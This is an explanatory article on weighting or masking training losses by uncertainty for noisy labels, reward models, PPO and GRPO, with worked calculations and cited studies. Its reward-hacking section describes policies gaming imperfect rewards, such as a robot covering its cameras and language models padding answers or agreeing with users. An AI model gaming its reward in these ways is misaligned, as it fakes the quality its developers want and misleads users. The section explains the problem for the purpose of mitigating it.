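# Weighting or masking training losses by uncertainty, for noisy labels and learned reward models

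## What does it mean to weight or mask a loss by uncertainty?

Loss weighting gives some training examples more influence over a machine learning model than others. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model's output fits an example's label. After each small batch of examples, the training program computes the gradient of the average loss (the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would raise the loss fastest) and moves the parameters the opposite way. An ordinary average weights every example equally. Uncertainty weighting instead weights each example according to an estimate of how much its label or reward can be trusted. Masking an example means giving it a weight of zero.

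Weighting or masking a loss by uncertainty is worthwhile because training labels are often wrong. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real-world datasets are wrong. The survey also describes experiments in which deep networks fitted whole training sets with any proportion of corrupted labels, then did poorly on new data. A similar problem arises with language models, because much of their supervision is a person's preference between two answers or a score from another model, which can also be wrong.

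### The weighted loss

Suppose that five photographs each carry the label "cat" or "dog", and that a classifier currently gives those labels probabilities of 0.90, 0.82, 0.67, 0.61 and 0.05. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, which comes to 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 3.0. Either the fifth label is wrong or the fifth animal is one that the model cannot yet recognise. The weighted loss over n examples is

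L = (w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and wᵢ its weight. Weights are zero or positive, since a negative weight would reward the model for fitting an example badly, which Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, warn can make training unstable.

| Weights on the five photographs | Sum of wᵢℓᵢ | Sum of wᵢ | Loss | Multiplier on the gradient of photographs 1–4 | Multiplier on photograph 5 |
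|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4.2 | 5 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Soft: 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.2 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Mask: 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1.2 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 |

The fifth photograph influences training more than its weight suggests. With cross-entropy, an example's pull on the model's output is proportional to one minus the probability the model gives its label, so the fifth photograph has a pull of 0.95, and the other four have a combined pull of 1.00. Under equal weights, the one suspect label supplies almost half of the total pull. The soft weight cuts that to about a sixth. Masking lowered the loss from 0.84 to 0.30 without changing the model, so a lower training loss under a mask is no evidence of a better model.

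Dividing by the sum of the weights shifts influence from the doubtful example to the others. If the program always divided by five instead, the soft and masked losses would be 0.36 and 0.24, photographs 1 to 4 would keep their multiplier of 0.20, and the whole update would shrink. Both conventions are in use. In Song and colleagues' formulas, methods that reweight examples divide by the batch size, while methods that select examples divide by the number they keep. Ren and colleagues make the weights in each batch sum to one, because otherwise changing the weights can also change the effective learning rate, the size of the step that training takes. But with this normalization, if a mask keeps only one of the five photographs, the full-sized step depends on that photograph alone, which has five times its usual influence. If the mask keeps none, the formula divides zero by zero and the program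 needs a special case.

In language models, the loss is often computed per token, a word or piece of a word, and tokens are routinely masked for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. For instance, training code masks the user's prompt so that the model learns to write responses rather than predict questions. The gradient each token receives also depends on the divisor used to average the loss. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example with two responses, one of four tokens and one of seven. When the code averages over each response's own tokens, each token receives a gradient of 0.25 in the short response and 0.14 in the long one. With a fixed divisor of seven, every token receives 0.14.

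### How labels go wrong

A noisy label is a label that may be wrong, whatever its source. Its error rate, ρ, is the probability that it is wrong. In the simplest model, called symmetric noise, labels flip at random to a wrong class, with the same probability regardless of the input or the true class. With ten classes and ρ = 0.2, a label stays correct with probability 0.8 and becomes each of the nine wrong classes with probability of about 0.022. Symmetric noise is easy to add to a clean dataset for an experiment.

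Real labeling mistakes have more structure. In class-dependent noise, the probability of each recorded label depends on the true class. In Song and colleagues' example, a dog is more likely to be mislabeled "cat" than "fish". A table of probabilities, with a row for each true class and a column for each recorded label, fully describes this kind of noise. In input-dependent noise, the chance of error also depends on the particular example. A radiologist, for instance, may miss faint lesions more often than obvious ones. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) treats input-dependent noise as the better model of actual annotation errors. It is also much harder to describe, because each input may have its own error rate.

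Systematic error is the extreme case, in which ρ comes close to 1 over some recognisable part of the data. An AI judge that favours long answers will consistently mislabel pairs in which the longer answer is worse. Lambert notes that frontier models such as GPT-4 have shown this bias, along with a preference for text resembling their own. Collecting more labels helps with random noise but not with systematic error. A hundred independent labels with ρ = 0.2 will include about 80 correct ones, so a majority vote recovers the truth, whereas a hundred labels from the biased judge can all agree and still be wrong.

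### Two kinds of uncertainty

During training, ρ is seldom available for an individual example. Training instead relies on an estimate of uncertainty, perhaps from the model's own probabilities or from disagreement among several models, and that estimate can reflect two different situations.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the two kinds of uncertainty with two questions: will a tossed coin show heads or tails, and does the Swahili word "kichwa" mean head or tail? Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure of both answers. The uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric because it comes from randomness in the process, and even the best possible model can give only probabilities. The uncertainty about the word is epistemic because it comes from missing knowledge, and a dictionary would resolve it. According to the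 review *Machine Learning* (2025), epistemic uncertainty in machine learning usually concerns the model's parameters after training, and more training data would reduce it.

The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends partly on how the input is described. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of data points that overlap when the model has one measurement of each point but separate cleanly when it has two, so some of the apparent randomness came from a poor description of the input. The distinction still matters for weighting, because more examples of a neglected kind reduce epistemic uncertainty, and a rule that discards whatever the model is unsure of removes those examples. Genuine disagreement among labellers is a separate case, since each label may be an honest report and the split between them may be worth learning.

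Developers long used uncertainty estimates mainly to judge a model's finished output. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards using them to steer the model, including during training against a learned reward.

### From preferences to a reward model

Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers commonly train a second model to score answers. People, or an AI judge, see two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. A reward model r then learns to give each response a single number, under an assumption called the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

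P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the prompt and y₁ and y₂ are the responses. Two responses with equal scores each have a probability of 0.5 of being preferred, and a response that leads by one point has a probability of 0.73. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. The loss on a labelled pair is −log σ(Δ), where Δ is the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and training minimizes the average loss over all pairs. A weight on a pair multiplies that pair's term in the average, as it did for the photographs.

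Wrong labels also do disproportionate damage in reward model training. The gradient of a pair's loss with respect to Δ, the score of the response labelled better minus the score of the other, has magnitude 1 − σ(Δ). Once the reward model scores good responses three points above bad ones, this magnitude is about 0.05 for a correctly labelled pair and 0.95 for a pair with its label reversed, about twenty times as large. A correctly labelled pair unlike anything the model has learned can produce an equally large gradient, so gradient size alone doesn't distinguish it from a mislabelled pair.

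### From a reward model to a policy

The model that produces the responses is the policy, π. Training it against the reward model means maximising the average of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The second term is the KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually a copy of the policy from before this stage. A response that the policy now produces ten times as often as the reference did costs 2.3β. The purpose of the penalty, according to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is to keep the policy close to the training distribution, where the reward model's scores rest on data. It is a crude form of caution, because it charges for distance whether or not the reward model happens to be reliable at that distance. Lambert observes that the penalty has become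 less common as training has moved towards rewards that a program can check, such as the answer to a mathematics problem, and that many developers now switch it off.

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is the older of two widely used methods for this maximisation. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an additional network predicts the score to expect. The advantage, A, is the actual score minus the predicted one. Each response contributes A times the gradient of its log-probability to the parameter update, so a positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. PPO also masks a token's loss once the token's probability has moved far enough in the intended direction since the policy wrote it. This mask depends on the change in probability rather than on uncertainty, and Lambert points out that it can cut off learning on rare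 but important tokens, such as key steps in a chain of reasoning.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does without the extra network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced it, has the policy write a group of G responses to the same prompt (64 in its experiments) and compares them with each other:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

If four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the first response gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards for that prompt contribute nothing to the policy update. If developers keep the KL penalty, they add it directly to the loss, so it doesn't change the advantages.

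In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This does not train the policy. Choosing the highest score tends to favor responses that the reward model overrates.

### Reward hacking

The same tendency affects every method that strongly optimizes an imperfect score. In reward hacking, a policy raises its measured reward by exploiting errors in that reward, without the improvement its designers intended. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats an example from Amodei and colleagues (2016), in which a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its cameras. For language models, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists padded answers and agreement with whatever the user believes among the usual forms.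 It traces the problem to optimization that carries the policy into regions where the reward model had little training data. In experiments that measure how true quality declines as optimization continues, the problem is called overoptimization.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this requires one of the two rewards to be constant, so it almost never holds. Building a reward model carefully therefore cannot remove the danger entirely, but developers can still choose how to treat the scores that look least reliable.

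### Four operations and their gradients

Discussions of uncertainty in training often conflate four ways to treat a doubtful example. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, distinguishes work that penalises uncertain responses from work that filters them out, and the difference is larger than it sounds. For example, a GRPO group might have rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, which give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, with the first reward in doubt.

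Masking the first response sets its gradient to zero, so only what the policy learns from the other three can move it towards or away from that response. Even a plain mask also requires a decision about whether to include the doubtful reward in the group's mean and standard deviation. Including it leaves the other three advantages unchanged, while excluding it changes them to +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71.

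Down-weighting an example shrinks its gradient but keeps the direction the same. At a weight of 0.5, the first response's contribution falls from +1 to +0.5. The policy still moves towards the response at any weight above zero.

Lowering the reward can reverse the direction of the update. The usual method, pessimism, subtracts an amount proportional to the uncertainty. Subtracting 0.5 leaves the first response with an advantage of +0.30. Subtracting 1 takes it to −0.58, so training discourages a response that may have been good. The second response's advantage also rises from +1 to +1.51 and then to +1.73, even though its reward was not uncertain. Best-of-n selection has no gradient to shrink, so the only options are to remove a candidate or lower its score.

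Correcting the loss for a known error rate works on another principle, and every example stays in. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) credits Natarajan and colleagues with a version from 2013 that applies to any loss when the noise depends only on the class. For two classes and symmetric flips it replaces the loss on the given label with

[(1 − ρ) × loss on the given label − ρ × loss on the other label] / (1 − 2ρ)

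Averaged over the random flips, this corrected loss equals the loss on the true labels. The correction increases each label's pull on the model, so that the wrong pulls cancel over many examples. With ρ = 0.2, the loss on the fifth photograph rises from 3.0 to 3.98 and its pull from 0.95 to 1.28, whereas down-weighting a doubtful label would reduce both. As ρ approaches one half, the divisor approaches zero and the corrected losses vary wildly. Another version, which Song and colleagues describe as forward correction, mixes the expected flips into the model's prediction before computing the loss. This reduces the fifth photograph's loss from 3.0 to 1.47 and its pull from 0.95 to 0.12. Both versions depend on a good estimate of the error rates, which generally requires some data with clean labels.

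Correction requires only the rates at which labels are wrong, whereas weighting requires an estimate of which examples are worse than others. If every label is equally likely to be wrong, every weight shrinks by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized and leaves the loss unchanged. The benefit of a weight or a mask therefore depends on how well the uncertainty estimate separates bad supervision from good, which is hard to do. Ren and colleagues note that a high loss suggests a wrong label in one dataset and a rare class in another. Song and colleagues report that older data-cleaning methods tended to discard many correctly labelled examples along with the wrong ones. When does treating doubtful supervision differently give a better training signal than using all of it?

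## When does dropping a doubtful example cost more than it saves?

A doubtful label usually carries some information, and masking it discards that information along with any error. If the error rates are known, a short calculation shows how much information is lost.

### What a noisy label is worth

Suppose several independent instruments measure the same quantity. Each is right on average, and instrument i has error variance vᵢ. An average with weights wᵢ that sum to one has variance w₁²v₁ + w₂²v₂ + …. This is smallest when wᵢvᵢ is the same for every instrument, because otherwise moving a little weight from an instrument with a higher wᵢvᵢ to one with a lower wᵢvᵢ would reduce the variance. The best weights are therefore proportional to 1/vᵢ, which is called inverse-variance weighting. With these weights, the variance is 1/(1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + …), so each instrument adds 1/vᵢ to the total information,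 the reciprocal of the variance. An instrument with a large variance adds little, but its best weight is still above zero as long as its variance is finite.

The same reasoning applies to labels. Suppose the true label is +1 or −1 and averages μ over a group of similar inputs, and random errors flip each label with probability ρ. The recorded labels then average (1 − ρ)μ − ρμ = (1 − 2ρ)μ. Their variance is 1 − (1 − 2ρ)²μ², which is close to 1 when the signal is weak, meaning μ is near zero and the two labels are almost equally common. Dividing a recorded label by 1 − 2ρ restores the correct average but raises the variance to about 1/(1 − 2ρ)², so a label with error rate ρ carries about (1 − 2ρ)² as much information as a clean label. That is also the best weight for the rescaled label. Rescaling has already multiplied the label by 1/(1 − 2ρ), so the best weight for the recorded label is proportional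 to 1 − 2ρ.

For any set of weights, the worth of a dataset in clean labels is

(Σ wᵢ(1 − 2ρᵢ))² / Σ wᵢ²

Suppose a dataset has 600 reliable labels with an error rate of 5% and 400 doubtful ones with a higher rate. Each reliable label is worth 0.81 of a clean label, so together they are worth 486 clean labels. A doubtful label is worth 0.16 of a clean label at an error rate of 30%, and only 0.01 at 45%.

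| Treatment of the 1,000 labels | Worth if the doubtful 400 have 30% errors | Worth if they have 45% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weights | 550 | 490 |
| Equal weights | 490 | 336 |
| Mask the doubtful 400 | 486 | 486 |

Optimal weighting is never worse than masking, because it can give a label zero weight. It does so only at an error rate of ρ = 0.5, where the label is a coin toss. Masking is better than equal weighting once the error rate of the doubtful labels exceeds about 30%. The exact threshold depends on how many labels are doubtful. It is 27.5% for a handful of doubtful labels among many with 5% errors, and rises to 39% if 900 of the 1,000 labels are doubtful, because masking would leave only 100.

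*Learning from Multiple Corrupted Sources, with Application to Learning from Label Proportions* (Scott and Zhang, 2019) derives the same weights from a bound on a classifier's error. For several sources with symmetric noise, the bound is tightest when the weight on a source's average corrected loss is proportional to n(1 − 2ρ)², where n is the number of labels from that source. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) proves a looser limit that holds for every learning algorithm. Under that limit, the 400 labels with 30% errors could be worth as many as 160 clean ones, compared with 64 in the calculation above.

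### What the calculation assumes

Setting the weights requires knowing the error rates. If a developer sets the weights for 30% errors and the true rate is 45%, the dataset is worth 458 clean labels, fewer than with masking. The opposite mistake does less harm here. With weights set for 45% errors and a true rate of 30%, the dataset is worth 514 clean labels, still more than with masking.

The errors must also be independent. If a habit the labellers share gives the 400 doubtful labels a pairwise correlation of just 0.01, their average varies as much as the average of 80 independent labels, and they are worth about 13 clean labels instead of 64.

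The assumption of a weak signal favours keeping doubtful labels. When the clean labels in a group split 90 to 10 instead of nearly evenly, a few of them are enough to show which label is more common, and noisy labels add less. With that split, masking does better than equal weights in the same example once the error rate reaches about 20%.

Crammer, Kearns and Wortman (2005), in *Learning from Data of Variable Quality*, studied the choice between equal weights and masks. Their learner receives piles of labels with known noise rates, pools some of them with equal weight and ignores the rest. Adding a noisier pile reduces the error from having few examples but increases the error from wrong labels, and their algorithm finds the cut-off with the best guarantee. In one simulation, twelve piles had error rates from 0.1% to 50%, and the noisier piles were generally larger. The algorithm correctly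 kept the eight cleanest piles, with error rates up to 10%, and dropped 11,500 of the 15,170 examples. The weak-signal formula would also have kept the piles with 20% and 30% errors, but in this simulation the input completely determined the true label, so the signal was as strong as possible.

All these results also assume that both groups of examples provide information about the same quantity. In the simulation of Crammer and colleagues, every pile drew its inputs from one distribution, so dropping a pile left fewer examples but of the same kinds. Real masks usually remove some kinds of example more than others.

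### When the mask depends on the input

Suppose the 600 reliable labels are for photographs taken by day and the 400 doubtful ones are for photographs taken at night. Masking the doubtful labels still leaves the equivalent of 486 clean labels, but all of them are for daytime photographs. The model then has no labels for learning to tell cats from dogs at night, whereas the full dataset would have supplied the equivalent of 64 clean ones.

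If a mask keeps an input x with probability m(x), the model trains on inputs in proportion to p(x)m(x) instead of their natural frequency p(x). Statisticians call this selection bias. Where m(x) is zero, the loss has no terms, so the model's output there depends on how it extrapolates from other inputs. That may be good enough if cats at night look much like cats by day, but you can't check this with the training loss or with a validation set filtered by the same mask.

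Importance weighting is the standard remedy for training on the wrong mix of inputs. It multiplies each example's loss by the input's frequency in the target data divided by its frequency in the training data. This can undo a small positive weight but not a mask, because a masked input has a training frequency of zero and the ratio would require dividing by it.

With a flexible model and plenty of data, a positive weight that depends only on the input may not need correcting. The best prediction at each input depends on the labels found there, and multiplying their losses by the same positive number leaves it unchanged. A rule that also depends on the label is more dangerous. If honest labellers split 70 to 30 on some input and the rule drops the minority labels as suspect, the model learns to be certain of the majority label even though 30% of the labellers disagreed.

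A model can learn a region of inputs well from noisy labels if there are enough of them, because a majority vote overcomes independent errors. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* proves a general version of this for noise whose rate varies from input to input. If the error rate stays below one half everywhere, any algorithm that converges on the best classifier for the noisy distribution also converges on the best one for the clean distribution. The result assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't settle what to do with 400 labels, but it does mean that masking can permanently stop a model from learning a region that it would have learned from more noisy labels.

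### Why a lower noise rate is not the goal

A common argument for weighting by confidence is that it lowers the noise rate of the training data. Xu, Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues (2026) give a proof in *MAST*, which describes a system for finding animal sounds in recordings from rainforests and other habitats. A detector trained on a small set of expert labels marks sounds in a large unlabelled archive. A new detector then trains on those marks, with each clip's detection loss multiplied by the average confidence of its marks. The proof assumes that marks with higher confidence are less likely to be wrong. It follows in one step that the average error rate, weighted by confidence, is no higher than the unweighted average, because marks with lower error rates get more weight.

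The proposition is correct and holds for the 1,000 labels above. With 30% errors in the doubtful group, the unweighted noise rate is 15%. The optimal weights lower it to 10.7%, and the mask lowers it to 5%. Yet the dataset is worth 486 clean labels with the mask and 550 with the optimal weights. The noise rate is the wrong measure because it doesn't account for how many labels remain, so minimizing it would mean training on only the single most trusted label.

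The noise rate also doesn't reflect which inputs remain. Error on the full distribution is the average of the errors in each region, weighted by how common each region is. Suppose that 60% of photographs are taken in the daytime and the rest at night, and that masking the night photographs lowers the daytime error from 6% to 5% but raises the night error from 20% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The mask makes the training labels cleaner but raises the overall error from 11.6% to 23%.

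The experiments in *MAST* show how much coverage matters, but they do not isolate the effect of the weighting because none of the reported runs switches it off. At a new rainforest site, a detector trained only on the confidence-weighted marks was right in 97% of its detections but found only 12% of the sounds. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.21, compared with 0.45 for the detector that had produced the marks. A second stage of training on the expert labels raised F1 to 0.54. As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, a sound that the first detector systematically misses never receives a mark, so no weight on the marks can recover it.

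A separate experiment in the same paper held label quality and quantity fixed and compared two detectors, each trained on 1,000 expert-labelled clips. The detector trained on the first 1,000 clips in chronological order had an F1 score of 0.54, while the one trained on clips spread evenly over 24 hours scored 0.67. A mask that removes mostly night recordings, or mostly faint calls, narrows coverage in a similar way, but experiments are needed to show whether real masks fall mainly on hard and rare examples.

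### Correcting the loss instead

Loss correction keeps every example, so it avoids selection bias. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) proved that a classifier trained on the corrected loss approaches the best achievable loss on clean labels as the data grow. The guarantee weakens as noise rises, because its main error term contains the factor 1/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), where ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the rates at which positive and negative examples are mislabeled.

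A simpler method needs only one weight for each recorded class. If ρ₊ is the share of true positives recorded as negatives, and ρ₋ the share of true negatives recorded as positives, then recorded positives get a weight of (1 + ρ₊ − ρ₋)/2 and recorded negatives get (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2. When 40% of true positives are recorded as negatives and no true negatives are recorded as positives, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, because a recorded negative may well be a positive. If the two error rates are equal, so are the weights, because symmetric noise shrinks the difference between the classes' probabilities without changing which class is more likely for a given example. On a synthetic dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted, both methods reached more than 88% accuracy.

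Corrected losses still need weighting, because correction amplifies the noisiest labels most. If a developer corrects both groups of the 1,000 labels and then averages them equally, the result is equivalent to 309 clean labels when the noisier group has 30% errors and only 25 when it has 45%, far fewer than with the mask. Weighting the corrected loss by (1 − 2ρ)² raises the 30% figure to 550. Scott and Zhang give a similar warning about equal weights. With nine sources at 1% errors and one at 49%, equal weights on the corrected losses make their error bound more than ten times as large as the best weights do.

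With more than two classes, the correction needs T, the full table of mislabelling probabilities. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) compared forward correction, which applies T to the model's predictions, with backward correction, which multiplies the losses by the inverse of T and generalises the method of Natarajan and colleagues. Forward correction usually worked better, perhaps because inverting T can magnify small numerical errors.

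They also estimated T without any clean labels. They first trained a network on the noisy labels as they were. For each class, they then picked an input that the network assigned to that class with very high probability, assumed it truly belonged there, and used the network's probabilities for the other classes as estimates of the chances of mislabelling. This works only if every class has inputs that unmistakably belong to it and the network models the noisy labels accurately.

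The table below gives test accuracy after Patrini and colleagues changed 60% of the labels in each affected class to one particular wrong class. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

| Dataset | Clean labels, no correction | Noisy labels, no correction | Forward correction, true T | Forward correction, estimated T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
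| MNIST | 97.9% | 53.0% | 97.3% | 64.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 32-layer network | 90.1% | 53.6% | 87.6% | 77.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.5% | 17.1% | 68.4% | 15.9% |

With the true table, correction recovers almost everything, even though most labels in the affected classes are wrong. The errors always go to the same wrong class, so they are still informative if the pattern is known. With an estimated table, the benefit shrinks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and disappears on CIFAR-100, where each class has few images for estimating it. The CIFAR results come from single runs.

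Forward correction helped less with real noise. On a million clothing photographs with naturally noisy labels, it raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%, even though its table of label-error rates came from images with both clean and noisy labels. A single table for the whole dataset can't account for some photographs being harder to label than others, and Scott and Zhang observe that the error rate for each individual input is rarely known. The noisy photographs were still worth keeping. Training on 50,000 clean images alone gave 75.2% accuracy, and starting that training from the network that had learned from the noisy million raised it to 80.4%.

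### Weights that fade during training

The calculations so far assume that weights change what a model learns. This is true of an average and of a simple model that cannot fit every example. A deep network can often fit every example, and then there is no trade-off between examples for the weights to affect.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. The weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs early in training, but this effect had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. Networks trained with different class weights then agreed on 82% of test images on average, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%). The effect faded even when they flipped 5% of the training labels,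 because the network could still fit every label, including the wrong ones.

The effect of a weight fades during training because of the shape of the cross-entropy loss. Once the network fits an example well, the loss is roughly e⁻ᵐ, where m is the margin by which the recorded label's score exceeds the next highest. Multiplying the loss by w gives e^−(m − ln w), so a weight acts like a fixed shift in the margin. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margins while the shift stays the same. For a weight of 1/256 the shift is about 5.5, which matters when margins are around 5 but hardly at all once they reach 500. Earlier work had proved that in linear models, the boundary between the classes approaches a position that depends only on where the examples lie.

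Anything that stops the margins from growing should therefore preserve the weights' effect. In the experiments, a penalty on large parameters (L2 regularisation) restored part of it. Dropout, which switches off random units during training but doesn't limit parameter size, did not. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also restored part of the effect, though Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain why. Stopping training early also preserves the effect. Developers typically fine-tuned the language model BERT for three or four passes through the data, but the effect of the more extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle.

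Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later supplied theory for these observations in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, which analysed how weights affect the path of training and the final model's performance on new data. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), weights can still help when training ends after a finite number of steps, because they affect the margins and make the training distribution more like the target distribution.

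The effect of a mask should not fade as the effect of a weight does. As w approaches zero, the shift in the margin grows without limit, and at zero the example is absent from training. Byrd and Lipton's results support this indirectly. When they removed examples of one class from the training set, the networks' predictions shifted towards the other class and stayed shifted, and weighting the loss to compensate did not bring them back. However, they removed examples by class and did not test masks on doubtful labels.

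This gives masks an advantage that the table of clean-label equivalents leaves out. A wrong label with a weight of 0.1 still pulls the network in the wrong direction, and a network that trains long enough will eventually fit it. Masking prevents this unless the mask changes during training and readmits the label. The case for masking labels that are probably wrong therefore gets stronger with more passes over the same data, but the selection bias from masking also persists however long the network trains.

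### When the model sets its own weights

Inverse-variance weighting needs a variance for each example, and one way to get it is to have the model predict it. Kendall and Gal popularised this approach for computer vision in 2017. For a numerical target y, the network outputs a prediction f and a variance s², and the loss is

(y − f)² / (2s²) + ½ log s²

The gradient with respect to the prediction is (f − y)/s², so each example is weighted by the inverse of the variance the network predicts for it. The logarithm penalizes large variances, which prevents the network from minimizing the loss by predicting infinite variance for every example. If the predicted variances are accurate, this is the optimal weighting derived above, and it doesn't require known error rates.

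The network learns the variance from its own errors. For an example with error r = y − f, the loss is lowest when s² = r², whether the error comes from a noisy target or from a prediction that is still poor. At that variance, the gradient with respect to the prediction has size 1/|r|. Suppose the errors are about 0.1 in an easy region and about 1 in a difficult one. The gradient in the difficult region would be ten times as large as in the easy one under ordinary squared error, but with the learned variance it is only a tenth as large. The network then improves slowly where it is worst, so the errors there stay large and make the region look noisy.

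Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, demonstrated this failure on a synthetic example, where training got stuck at a very poor fit. They traced the problem to the loss itself, although other conditions made it worse. Their fix, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by its predicted variance raised to a power β, treating the multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient. At β = 0 this is the original loss. At β = 1 the variance cancels from the prediction's gradient, leaving the gradient of ordinary squared error. Values in between keep part of the weighting. A suitable β largely fixed the problem in their example, but it gave up some of the inverse-variance weighting that motivated the loss.

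## How is uncertainty measured, and how far can the number be trusted?

Developers compute weights from several kinds of uncertainty estimate. The estimate can be a variance that the network itself predicts, or it can come from disagreement among models, from how closely a response resembles the training data, or from a language model's own probabilities. Each measures something that tends to accompany wrong labels.

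### Calibration and ranking

Weighting by uncertainty requires a confidence estimate that ranks wrong labels below right ones, including on outputs unlike the data used to build the estimate. Many papers report calibration instead. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and actual accuracy across bins. A common measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct item has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence ranks correct items above wrong ones no better than chance.

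An estimator can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for choosing which labels to mask. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong. Estimator A gives every label a confidence of 0.80. Estimator B gives 0.99 to 800 labels, of which 40 are wrong, and 0.90 to the other 200, of which 160 are wrong. If a developer masks the 200 labels with the lowest confidence, breaking ties at random, A's mask removes 40 wrong labels on average and B's removes 160, although only A is calibrated.

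| | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.17 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Wrong labels among the 200 masked | about 40 | 160 |
| Error rate of the 800 labels kept | 20% | 5% |
| Worth of the 800 labels in clean labels | 288 | 648 |

By the weak-signal formula from the previous section, all 1,000 labels, weighted equally, are as useful as 360 clean ones. Masking with the perfectly calibrated estimator therefore lowers that number, while masking with the badly overconfident one nearly doubles it.

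Calibration matters for soft weights because the best weight, 1 − 2ρ, depends on the actual error rate ρ. A developer with some clean labels can rescale the confidences to match the observed accuracy, but this doesn't change their order, so it can't correct a wrong ranking.

The ranking also has to hold among the items that training compares. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, with a confidence of 0.95 in every easy answer and 0.05 in every hard one. This confidence is perfectly calibrated, and with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, its AUROC is 0.95. But the confidence is the same for right and wrong answers to the same question, and those are the answers that GRPO compares within each group.

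Their experiments showed a similar split in nine open models from 2024. They sampled 30 answers to each question and paired right answers with wrong ones. In the best-calibrated method, the model judged its own answer as 0 or 1. This method had an ECE of 0.005 after rescaling but scored the right answer higher in only 52.2% of pairs. P(True), the probability that the model assigned to the verdict "1", had a higher ECE of 0.030 but scored the right answer higher in 62.3% of pairs.

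### The main estimators

| Estimator | What developers train | Uncertainty score | Cost of scoring one response | Kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | K complete models | Standard deviation of K scores | K passes, with K models in memory | Epistemic |
| Small heads | K small networks on one shared model | Standard deviation of K scores | One pass through the shared model | Epistemic, in the heads only |
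| Low-rank adapters | K small sets of changes to one shared model | Standard deviation of K scores | K passes, with one large model in memory | Epistemic |
| Dropout at prediction time | One model | Standard deviation over K random passes | Up to K passes | Intended as epistemic |
| Bayesian last layer | One model | √(zᵀH⁻¹z) | One pass and a small calculation | Epistemic, in the last layer only |
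| Predicted variance | One model with a second output | The variance it outputs | One pass | Aleatoric |
| Repeated answers | Nothing extra | Share of n answers that agree | n answers | A mixture |
| Token probabilities | Nothing extra | Probability of the verdict given | One answer | A mixture |

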